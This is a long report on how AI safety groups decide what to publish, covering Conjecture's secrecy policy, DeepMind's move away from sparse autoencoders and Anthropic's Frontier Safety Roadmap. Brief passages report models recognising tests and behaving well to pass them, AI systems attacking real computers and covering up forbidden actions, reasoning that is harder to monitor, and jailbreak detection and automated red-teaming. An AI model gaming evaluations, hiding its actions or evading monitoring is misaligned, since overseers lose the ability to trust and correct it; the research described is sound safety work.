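The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of an information hazard in 2011, according to the EA Forum's *Information hazard*. Publishing a belief can be hazardous even without a method. Suppose a respected safety group writes that it is studying a neglected training technique because it expects the technique to greatly improve models' long-term planning. Capabilities researchers who had ignored the technique would then have a reason to try it. They could not use the probe team's belief that future models will behave well in tests.

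The harm also depends on who states the idea. One LessWrong commenter thought that somebody had probably already proposed the next big advance in AI and been ignored, because the idea sounded implausible or had not yet worked well. A stranger who names the right idea does little harm, since strangers make such claims all the time, but a prominent researcher who names it in a keynote speech might do a lot. So the groups whose reasons newcomers most want to read also need to be the most careful.

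Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) gives five examples of information that staff should presume to be hazardous. Three are technical: code that trains models faster, a new technique for doing so, and a new theory that leads to such a technique. The other two concern strategy. Staff were not to let outsiders know that Conjecture had used a published technique for faster training, or even that it was interested in one. Such techniques were already public, but Conjecture feared that its interest would draw more attention to them.

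Conjecture sorted its projects into three levels. Only named individuals could know about a secret project, and only certain groups, such as the staff of Conjecture and Redwood, could know about a private one. Anyone could know about a public project. Each secret or private project had an access document listing who knew about it and which facts they could share more widely. Connor Leahy, the chief executive, acted as coordinator and had access to every project. Anyone could ask to start a project in secret, and Leahy had to give a reason if he refused. Staff normally had to share secrets aloud, not in writing. Anyone who deliberately leaked a secret, including a senior leader, would lose their job.

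Conjecture justified these limits with arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%.

Similar arithmetic makes secrets hard to release. Everyone on a secret project had to agree before it could become private, and one reader noticed that unanimous agreement got harder to reach as more people knew the secret. If each member independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, a team of five will all agree 59% of the time and a team of 20 only 12% of the time. To make a private project public, the team also needed approval from a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Another reader worried that teams would lose months waiting for a busy coordinator.

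But Conjecture limited the policy to information that could speed up capabilities, and explicitly excluded risks to its reputation as a reason for secrecy. If someone asked directly, staff were supposed to admit that they were hiding things and explain why. Conjecture could have published its theory of change, its political assumptions and most of its doubts about its own research without breaking these rules.

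Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Conjecture*, a retrospective on the company's first eight months, reported that no other organisation had publicly made a similar commitment to secrecy, and that they knew of only one that had done so privately. Meanwhile, AI companies kept releasing more capable models. One small group's secrecy was not enough to slow everyone else down, though it may still have prevented leaks that nobody can count.

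Some people think strategy research in general is hazardous. When Rozendal and colleagues called for more of it, one reader was confused that anyone would want it done publicly. The reader thought it could increase risk, mainly by drawing attention to the wrong things, and declined to discuss details in public for that reason. Someone else asked whether well-known public strategy work, such as a paper on the dangers of groups acting alone, had really done more harm than good. Another participant answered that a private process can produce good public work. This seems a sensible compromise, since researchers can discuss worrying possibilities privately and publish whatever turns out to be safe.

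### The case against strong secrecy norms

In 2023 a researcher who had worked at Conjecture argued from experience that strong secrecy norms fail in predictable ways. He had once found the case for them convincing. He still thought someone who discovers how to train models 100 times faster should generally keep the method secret, but he believed people in alignment kept far too many ideas secret.

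He argued that people who hide an idea cannot learn that others have already tried it or can see why it is wrong. They also overrate it, because they see little point in searching the literature for an idea they do not plan to pursue. He had often heard someone describe an idea as extremely hazardous, then discovered that it had been public for years, with mixed results. Defenders of secrecy usually propose showing such ideas to a few trusted experts. He expected those experts to become overloaded, and doubted that the people prominent early in a field would produce most of its insights.

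Ideas that are kept secret do sometimes turn out to be good, though. One commenter had heard that people at Conjecture thought of chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step) and decided to keep it secret, shortly before outsiders published it. The commenter was not an insider, so the story may be wrong. If it is true, Conjecture was right that the idea was powerful but gained almost nothing by hiding it.

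The former Conjecture researcher also thought the norms encouraged a false picture of science, in which a lone genius solves the problem. In response, commenters cited Claude Shannon, who seems to have worked out the central results of information theory when nobody else was close. They then argued about how much sooner Shannon's theory made practical inventions possible. One pointed out that Richard Hamming, who invented the first efficient error-correcting code a few years later, shared an office with Shannon. Both sides can use this example, because Hamming may have needed Shannon's theory to invent the code, but may have been able to use it only because he had heard about it from a colleague.

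Secrecy also keeps useful ideas from becoming common knowledge and stops colleagues from helping each other. The best argument for secrecy is that a shared insight may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research if there are 10 to 100 times as many capabilities researchers, as one commenter guessed. This is a stronger reason to hide techniques than to hide research strategy. A group's reasons for studying deception, for example, are useful mainly to other people who want to prevent it.

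He also complained about how secrecy affects relationships. Refusing to tell a colleague something implies distrust, although Conjecture's arithmetic is a decent reply, because honest people let things slip too. Someone who claims to have a dangerous idea looks both brilliant and responsible, and nobody can check the claim. One commenter proposed calling such ideas trade secrets, which is a less flattering term. Leaders can also justify decisions with reasons they say are too hazardous to share, or use secrecy to isolate staff and threaten whistleblowers. Written rules that bind leaders are the obvious protection. Conjecture had such rules, but Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate. If Leahy was the suspect, the decision passed to the next person in line, perhaps with outside review.

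Nobody is penalized for claiming that a worthless idea is dangerous. Keeping quiet about such an idea does little harm in itself, as one reader pointed out, because the researcher can work on something else until somebody publishes it. But the researcher may never find out that the idea was worthless, and may trust their next guess too much.

He proposed treating an idea as hazardous only if there is strong evidence that it advances capabilities more than a typical conference paper and works on real systems at scale. The idea must also be new to the field and have no particular use for safety. The reader who had defended keeping quiet objected to requiring proof at scale, because an idea could be an important step towards human-level AI without improving current models, just as the first parts of a rocket would not have improved an aeroplane. This is a good objection, but most beliefs about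 which safety problems matter would not be hazardous even under a looser standard.

Hiding reasons also creates a problem for the people who still have to act on the conclusions. According to a critic of biosecurity work in the effective altruism community, Open Philanthropy's staff controlled the community's recruitment, were especially cautious about infohazards, and had too little time to explain their thinking to people individually. The critic said that junior people therefore deferred to senior ones without fully understanding why.

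When a belief is hazardous, a group can sometimes delay publishing it. If the belief is about a neglected technique that others would have tried within three months anyway, publishing now speeds them up by at most three months, and waiting three months to publish does no harm. If nobody else would have tried the technique for ten years, the group should leave the belief out of what it publishes.

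### Help for attackers

Some safety plans describe defences against people who want to steal or misuse a model. Conjecture left its security procedures out of its published policy for this reason, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly allows redactions in the company's risk reports.

Attackers mostly want technical details, such as which requests a filter misses or who has access to the model's files. A company can explain why it worries more about theft than misuse without revealing such details. Dates are harder to publish safely. If a company announces that it will be able to resist skilled state hackers by next summer, it also reveals that it probably can't yet. It could publish the goal without the date, but outsiders would then have no deadline to check. AI models may also read published safety plans and learn what their developers are looking for.

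### Senior researchers' time

The best evidence on how much time explanations take comes from Open Philanthropy, which decided in 2016 to publish fewer of them. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) described working for more than 70 hours on two blog posts about why reducing the risks of advanced AI was an outstanding opportunity for donors. Many other people also worked on the posts, which still gave only a broad outline because the full case rested on long conversations with experts. Readers who had not seen the full case sent few helpful criticisms, so Open Philanthropy relied on specialists for most of its feedback.

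Seventy hours is about 1.75 working weeks, compared with three in the earlier example about newcomers. If each senior week again counts as five junior ones, the writing would take the equivalent of about 2 junior person-months instead of 3.5. The net gain would rise from 1.3 to about 2.8 person-months, before subtracting the time of everyone who helped.

Open Philanthropy's grant staff used to write one document that both recommended a grant internally and explained it to the public. When other staff took over the public version, the grant staff had more time for their main work, but the public version became an extra job. A safety group that already writes internal memos could likewise avoid writing a separate public version by publishing the memos with light editing. But people may be less frank in memos they expect outsiders to read, as Carl Shulman warned about the Singularity Institute's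 board minutes.

Karnofsky wanted Open Philanthropy to explain fewer individual grants but still help people understand its overall approach. It kept publishing its reasons for choosing its focus areas, its annual reviews and important changes in its thinking. Karnofsky expected these to provide essentially all of the benefits it valued most. Because Open Philanthropy kept explaining its strategy, its decision to publish less about grants is a weak argument against publishing research strategy. A safety group could likewise explain its main choices once or twice a year without defending every project.

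In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, largely because it now worked with many donors. The old name also no longer felt right. In its early years the funder had published notes from nearly every conversation with experts and had written candidly about the possible downsides of new hires. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that such "radical transparency didn't scale well" as the organisation grew. The funder still listed openness among its values.

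Some of the time spent writing an explanation would be worthwhile even if nobody read it. In its earlier account, Open Philanthropy counted much of its writing time as refining and checking its own thinking, partly because grantees corrected it on important points. It also thought it could be just as open with far less effort if the practice were even moderately common. If that is true of AI safety, the first groups to explain their priorities will spend more effort than those that follow.

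A group can also lose time polishing its work. Leahy and colleagues reported that Conjecture had spent a few months making its research easier for funders to understand, which slowed the research down. They also called their wish to avoid embarrassing themselves "a bad policy" and promised to publish rougher work more often. Neel Nanda strongly agreed in a comment, but admitted that he had set himself the same lower standard and still mostly procrastinated.

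### Rivals, governments and the press

Publishing a strategy can offend people, and this can harm a group more than the effort of writing does. Karnofsky worried that opponents in policy debates could use a published plan to anticipate what Open Philanthropy's grantees would do. In rare cases, Open Philanthropy would therefore delay publishing even a grant's amount and recipient. AI posed another problem because some people saw concern about it as alarmist and anti-technology, while others saw it as overconfident and obsessed with technology. Misunderstandings like these could put off the specialists whose criticism Open Philanthropy needed most.

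Candid views about rivals can be especially damaging. In early 2026 Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". The government said it would remove Anthropic from federal systems and announced a deal with OpenAI. Apparently within hours, Dario Amodei wrote a memo to Anthropic's staff calling OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and Sam Altman's public statements "straight up lies" (Fortune, 2026). The memo leaked, and even people who sympathised with Anthropic criticised it, pointing out that many OpenAI employees had signed letters supporting Anthropic's position.

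According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the memo put negotiations with the government in jeopardy. Amodei apologised for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. By then the Pentagon had formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, but the dispute was already under way when he wrote the memo, so the memo can't have started it. Anthropic had not chosen to publish the memo, which shows that keeping angry remarks internal does not reliably prevent them from doing harm. Most research strategies do not need such remarks, although a company that justifies building advanced AI by pointing to its competitors will have to mention those competitors somehow.

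Beliefs about the distant future can cause political trouble too. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some people at Anthropic thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills also quoted Amodei's interviews and essays, and an old product slide, made public during litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Leaders at Meta and OpenAI had been speaking up for human control without naming Anthropic. Some AI leaders privately feared that talk of handing over decisions was contributing to a public backlash.

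Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei argued the coverage had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its reporting.

Amodei's interviews gave Mills material, but Amodei could also point to earlier essays and interviews in which he had supported democratic oversight. The slide had been private, and its most striking phrase became public without the reasoning behind it. A careful essay is a better way to introduce the public to a group with unusual beliefs about the future.

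Even people who want openness disagree about how frank a group should be. Commenting on Conjecture's retrospective, Ben Pace argued that a group must not sacrifice honesty for good relations, because nobody else may be able to explain what is going on. Nanda replied that frankness can destroy cooperation, and that cooperation can be worthwhile even with people whose actions seem extremely dangerous. Nanda thought people could hold clear beliefs without expressing all of them. That is reasonable advice about a group's opinions of other people, but it is less helpful for beliefs about the group's own research, because newcomers have no good way to guess them.

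### Promises and publicity

Publishing a plan also lets people hold the group to it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the company's original safety framework as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the commitment included a pause if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic replaced this commitment in 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now had "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models.

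A company that expects such complaints has a reason to be vague. Anthropic's new framework includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals that the company does not treat as commitments. Mowshowitz did not object in principle to publishing goals alongside commitments, and he sympathised with the difficulty of knowing every red line in advance, but he thought it was a bad sign to be unable to name any.

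Staying silent does not solve the problem, since people accused Anthropic in 2024 of breaking a promise that nobody could find in writing. Separating forecasts from promises would help more. MIRI wrongly forecast that its new research would not end soon, but this did little harm to its standing with the donors' reviewer. People who had relied on a promise to continue would probably have been less forgiving. If the probe team writes that it expects to abandon probes after two failures, it can later change its mind by explaining what it has learned.

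Publishing even a vague plan can make a group look responsible, and readers may relax without noticing that the group has ruled nothing out. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of something similar, "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", by which he meant praising human control without substantially changing what they were building. Mowshowitz made a related complaint about Anthropic, which had promised to make good arguments for its decisions but would itself judge which arguments were good.

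Conjecture said it hoped that publishing its secrecy rules would signal commitment, and it invited readers to shame it if it broke them. But outsiders could rarely tell whether it had broken them, because the rules covered information that Conjecture kept secret. One reader asked for an update in six months but noted that even an update might reveal too much.

If a group publishes a strategy it does not intend to follow, this at first mostly harms readers, such as donors who fund the group because of that strategy. Once readers notice the mismatch, they may also stop believing the group's honest explanations. A group can reduce this risk by saying what result would change its plan and when it will check for that result.

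| Cost | What triggers it | Does redaction or delay remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researchers learn where to look | A respected group names a neglected technique that it expects to work | Redaction does. Delay does if others would soon have tried the technique anyway |
| Attackers learn about defences | Technical details, or dates that reveal a current weakness | Redaction mostly does. Delay does if the company fixes the weakness first |
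| Senior researchers lose time | Explaining every decision, or polishing for many audiences | No, and deciding what to redact takes more time. Explaining only the main choices helps |
| The group offends rivals, officials or the public | Harsh judgements of other people, or strange-sounding beliefs about the future | Partly. Redaction removes insults and delay can protect negotiations, but private documents may leak |
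| People hold the group to an outdated plan | Promises, or forecasts that people mistake for promises | No. Labelling forecasts clearly and explaining changes helps |
| Readers trust a plan that constrains nobody | Goals that the group can drop or reinterpret freely | No. Redaction can make this worse by removing what readers could check |

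## What happens when a group says it has dropped a research direction?

Newcomers probably gain most from a group's openness when the group admits it no longer believes in something it used to work on. MIRI did this in 2020, but the research behind its change of mind was secret, so outsiders could not examine it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did it in March 2025 and also published the experiments.

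The Google DeepMind team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In its first progress update that year, the team gave its two main goals as scaling the method to larger models and doing more basic science on it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues later announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" and speculated that the whole field had invested too much in the method.

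### What the team tested

As a language model reads text, its internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers, and a single number seldom means much by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to describe this list using a few entries from a very large dictionary, and to rebuild the list from those entries. Researchers hope that each entry stands for something recognisable, such as a question mark or a threat of violence. They had mostly judged the method by how accurately it rebuilt the list and how few entries it needed. But nobody has the correct dictionary to compare it with, so a better score did not show that the entries were the concepts the model uses.

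The team therefore picked a practical task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the request includes a jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's safety training). It compared the autoencoders with linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples how much weight to give each number. The team expected the autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few dictionary entries should have to rely on relevant ones, while a linear probe can pick up any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless examples.

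The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks not in the training set. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as those asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

The linear probe made almost no mistakes. Probes that used a single dictionary entry could not fit the training examples. Those that used about 20 entries did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The researchers suspected that their autoencoders had seen too few conversations, so they trained them further on chat data. This closed only about half the gap.

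They also gave linear probes the rebuilt list instead of the original to find out what the autoencoders had lost. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original list | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Points lost with the rebuilt list | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
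| Points lost after further training on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss is tiny on familiar prompts but grows when the prompts change. The autoencoders seem to discard information that a probe needs to detect unfamiliar attacks, which would worry a company most.

They did help the team find accidental differences between the harmful and harmless sets. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best entries for telling the two sets apart responded to question marks, because the harmless set contained questions while every harmful example was an instruction. The team removed such differences before running the final comparison. This probably helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to look for them.

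### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues wrote that this experiment alone would not have changed their direction. But other researchers had also reported poor results when they used autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had compared autoencoders with simpler methods for building probes. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues recalled being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they looked hard for a strong simple alternative. Smith and colleagues argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods.

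That argument is sensible, but the evidence is less independent than it looks. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the DeepMind announcement and the Kantamneni paper, which came out of Nanda's group at MATS.

The team could not tell whether the problem was fixable. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would struggle. Or the autoencoders might have missed some concepts, and better training could help. The team guessed that both were partly true. MIRI had been similarly unsure about its failure in 2020, but here outsiders could run experiments to find out.

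The announcement was also useful to people who wanted to stay in the area. Smith and colleagues advised them to study why autoencoders fail, or how to train them more cheaply, and to spend less effort on improving the usual scores. The group said it might return if it found an especially important and tractable direction, or if others made significant progress on the main flaws. In the meantime, it planned to compare different models' internals, study models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and try to interpret models that reason before answering.

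The team published its findings informally because they did not suit a paper but might still help other researchers. Leaving the direction also made the team more willing to release unfinished work. It had changed the training method to discourage dictionary entries that respond to more than about a tenth of all text, which are often hard to interpret. One reader objected that this might break up meaningful features. A team member agreed that this was plausible and said the team would probably have checked more if it were continuing the work, but thought it better to release the idea than not.

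### How long the news took

In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda admitted to having learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was improving its scores without knowing whether that helped. That changed when the team started asking what it could do with the technique. If the team came to doubt the technique in the second half of 2024, the announcement followed within about nine months, and perhaps much sooner.

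Until shortly before then, a newcomer would have struggled to learn of the problem from papers. Kantamneni and Engels looked for published cases in which autoencoders had failed to help with a practical task and found surprisingly few. A student who began a six-month autoencoder project in January 2025 would have heard about the team's decision almost halfway through.

The team took longer to explain a broader change of mind. In March it said it hoped to write more "soon". Later that year, Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by reporting that the field's most ambitious vision, a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, was "probably dead". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gave the full explanation on 1 December. Over the past year, the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and had begun choosing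 concrete safety problems to work on. It measured its progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tests that stand in for the real goal.

The team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in its autoencoder work and would have progressed much faster if it had used such tasks from the start. A newcomer can apply that lesson to a project that doesn't involve autoencoders. One long-standing critic of interpretability remarked that "most people pivot quietly" and thanked Nanda for the post.

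### Whether others changed course

The Google DeepMind team asked researchers in companies and universities to join it in taking the pragmatic approach. Arb Research already listed this approach as a separate agenda in its 2025 survey, with an estimated 30 to 60 full-time workers. The survey includes the December post, so it must have come out within weeks of it, too soon for the post to have recruited many of those workers. The estimate is rough, and the names listed under the agenda include the philosopher David Chalmers. Nanda and colleagues credited other people in universities and the safety community with helping them reach their conclusions, so they were partly joining an existing trend.

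Teaching changed slowly. ARENA still taught sparse autoencoders about ten months after the March announcement. This is compatible with what Smith and colleagues recommended, because they kept autoencoders as a tool and found them useful for checking datasets. Nanda later summarized autoencoders as "pretty great" for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

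Research on autoencoders continued as well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data so that they could check results against known true features, which the DeepMind team could not do. Three of the four leading designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they accounted for around 71% of the variation in the data. This is the kind of work Smith and colleagues had asked for, since it tests the method's limits and shows how misleading a good score can be.

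Korznikov and colleagues wrote that they wanted to directly investigate doubts about the method raised by a growing number of negative results. So published failures influenced what at least one group studied. The announcement's effect is much harder to separate from the effect of the papers that appeared around the same time. Comparing the number of autoencoder projects before and after March 2025 would not isolate it, because people may have left the area after seeing the same bad results as the DeepMind team.

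### Anthropic's new priorities

Other prominent people were still optimistic in spring 2025. A month after the DeepMind announcement, Amodei wrote in an essay of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand AI systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful. A newcomer who read both would at least have known that the experts disagreed.

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's team announced its own change of direction in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had historically focused on fully understanding neural networks by splitting them into parts that people can interpret and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year it had moved substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning, and on finding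 the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and how training in one situation affects their behaviour in others.

Lindsey gave several reasons. Researchers can catch many problems by reading a model's answers and written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did this. Lindsey added that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so the team wants to get better at predicting the effects of that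 training.

The DeepMind team left autoencoders largely because the method had done badly in tests. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about how urgently Anthropic needs help with current models, so they are weaker evidence against the older agenda. A student who has several years to work and no models to release might reasonably continue with it.

The Anthropic team may have taken up to a year to announce the shift. Some hints appeared earlier. In October 2026 Anthropic wrote in a progress log that interpretability had become an important part of how it assesses its models' alignment. That month Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described an improved tool for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. A student would not have learned from either that fully decomposing networks was no longer the team's main focus.

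Lindsey's team had already influenced other researchers through its results. Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind opened their December 2025 post with the team's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misalignment in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. Lindsey's team measured how the model's internal activity differed between prompts about being in a test and prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference. Misalignment reappeared at a rate of about 8%. Nanda and colleagues used the success of this simple method to argue for practical work, a year before Lindsey's team explained its own priorities. That explanation is only days old, so it can't have changed many people's projects yet.

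### Redwood's early projects

Redwood Research changed direction earlier. Its project on stories with injuries used adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them. In his reply to Omega's critique of Redwood, Jacob Steinhardt criticised how the team carried out the project but defended its choice of problem. His defence gave researchers with a new approach a reason to try the problem again, which the failure alone would not have given them.

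Omega reported in the same critique, in March 2023, that Redwood would soon end its interpretability agenda. Outsiders therefore heard before the work had ended, earlier than in either company's case, but they heard it from critics. Omega wrote too early to know whether the junior people Redwood had brought in for this work would change topics as a result.

Redwood now works on very different problems. Buck Shlegeris, who left MIRI and now leads Redwood, has said he spends most of his time on "relatively cheap interventions that AI companies could implement" to reduce risk. A commenter on the DeepMind team's December post quoted this as a sign that much of the field had given up on solving alignment.

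### The case for carrying on

The same commenter was sceptical of how Nanda and colleagues had justified their decision. The commenter argued that if researchers must always have a theory of change and expect results within ten years, they will avoid the open-ended work that leads to major discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. The commenter worried that the next generation would give up on understanding intelligence "before they even know what they've given up on". Another participant replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest practical steps, and a third pointed out that curiosity had helped create dangerous AI.

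*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a more specific objection. Interpretability takes extra effort, but the pragmatic approach makes it compete with simpler methods that do not look inside the model. The projects that survive will be those that perform best on the chosen task, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. Nanda's team does let researchers explore freely for about two weeks before they look for an objective test of what they have found, but that is very little time for the discoveries the commenter had in mind.

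The March announcement drew narrower objections, mostly about whether the team had tested the right thing. One reader thought the comparison was unfair because the researchers had started with a human definition of harmful intent, and a probe trained on labelled examples is close to the ideal tool for finding it. The model might have its own, slightly different concept, which an autoencoder could still have found. The reader suggested testing whether autoencoders could predict what the model would do next, such as refuse a request.

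Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts should become less hopeful, but had never relied on that hope. Marks thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, even a vague understanding should already be useful. Marks expected most of interpretability's value to come from cases where people know what worries them but cannot collect data that isolates it.

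Marks's example was a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies too much on gender. Marks and colleagues had used autoencoders to remove the gender information without any examples that separated gender from profession. Marks conceded that deleting certain words also worked well, which made the result less impressive. Someone else doubted that the problem would arise often, since people could put the same effort into collecting better data. A newcomer deciding whether to work on autoencoders could start by looking for an important case in which nobody can collect better data.

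Some researchers still pursue the ambitious aim with a different method. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that people can study a network's neurons directly, without first using an autoencoder to untangle them. Cammarata had long accepted that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. Much of the evidence for this came from an old image model in which almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the model's design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

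testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, discusses a companion post from Goodfire about language models. In one experiment, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the model's error by only 2.9%. testingthewaters found the work convincing enough to expect that at least some of it would apply elsewhere, but noted that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it works on their private models.

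If Cammarata is right, the DeepMind team was correct to move away from autoencoders but may have been too pessimistic about understanding networks in detail. Nanda and colleagues had written that they were not calling for ambitious reverse-engineering to stop. A newcomer who deferred to the team and remembered only that the ambitious vision was "probably dead" could have left a direction that still had promise.

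## What do AI companies now publish about their safety priorities?

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each explained a change of direction. Fewer documents cover a whole company's safety priorities, and those from the three leading developers are quite different. Anthropic lists safety goals with dates and logs what happens to them. Google DeepMind has explained the assumptions behind its approach, and OpenAI has announced dates by which it wants AI to do research.

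### Why Anthropic replaced commitments with goals

Anthropic introduced its Frontier Safety Roadmap on 24 February 2026, in version 3 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Holden Karnofsky, who criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012, led the work on the new version, according to Williams and Freund's analysis on the blog of GovAI, an organisation that researches how to govern AI.

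In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) assessed the theory of change behind the old policy, which required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic had hoped this rule would push its own staff to build safeguards and lead other companies to adopt similar rules. It had also hoped that a model reaching one of these levels would provide evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, and that governments would be ready to help by the time it needed safeguards too difficult for one company.

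Anthropic judged that the first two hopes had mostly come true. It had built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The third hope had mostly failed, because Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had reached the level in question. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are usually available by the time such a trial ends. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards in the old policy looked impossible without their help.

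This is a good example of published strategic reasoning because readers can accept one step and reject the next. Someone might agree that the tests were ambiguous but conclude that Anthropic should have designed clearer ones before giving up its commitment to pause. A company also has an interest in finding a burdensome promise unworkable. Williams and Freund largely accepted Anthropic's justification, but argued that if one company can't solve the problem alone, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

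Publishing the policy also led to a small improvement. One of its thresholds was AI that could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could refer to either AI progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified within six weeks that it meant AI progress.

### Goals, deadlines and redactions

The Roadmap covers security (preventing model theft and tampering), safeguards against misuse, alignment, and policy. Anthropic gives two reasons for publishing it. Many of the goals need work from departments with different managers, and the company hopes that making the goals public will act as a "forcing function" that gets them to cooperate. It also wants to share its thinking about safety practices so that other developers publish goals it can learn from, and so that policymakers and customers know what to expect. Anthropic doesn't mention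 newcomers, which may be why the Roadmap is more like a project plan than a guide to what is worth studying.

Anthropic publishes a redacted version, which leaves out sensitive intellectual property and, sensibly, details about its current protections that would help attackers. It gives the full text to all full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Many people could therefore notice if the public version was misleading, though they would have to be willing to object.

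Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also requires the company's Risk Reports to discuss changes to the Roadmap and any missed goals. The company publishes these reports every three to six months to assess the dangers of its models and explain why it is going ahead with them.

The table shows what had happened to seven of the goals by 19 October 2026, the date of the latest changes to the Roadmap.

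| Goal | First deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Started two |
| Work out what an extremely secure research environment would need | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
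| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met on 8 July |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Get better at finding jailbreaks than outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |

These goals vary a lot in difficulty. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of old versions, records how confident the company was of meeting several goals when it set them. Anthropic was highly confident that it would finish the data report and choose the security projects, but only moderately confident about the jailbreak goal, which it described as a research problem. Such estimates help readers judge how ambitious each goal was.

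To meet the jailbreak goal, Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with people competing for rewards. The comparison covered 24 combinations of eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests took weeks to months. Outsiders cannot repeat this test, but they can see why Anthropic thinks it met the goal.

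### How much the change log explains

Anthropic added 12 entries to its log between April and October 2026. One corrects a typo, several only record that a goal is complete, and roughly four explain why the company's priorities changed.

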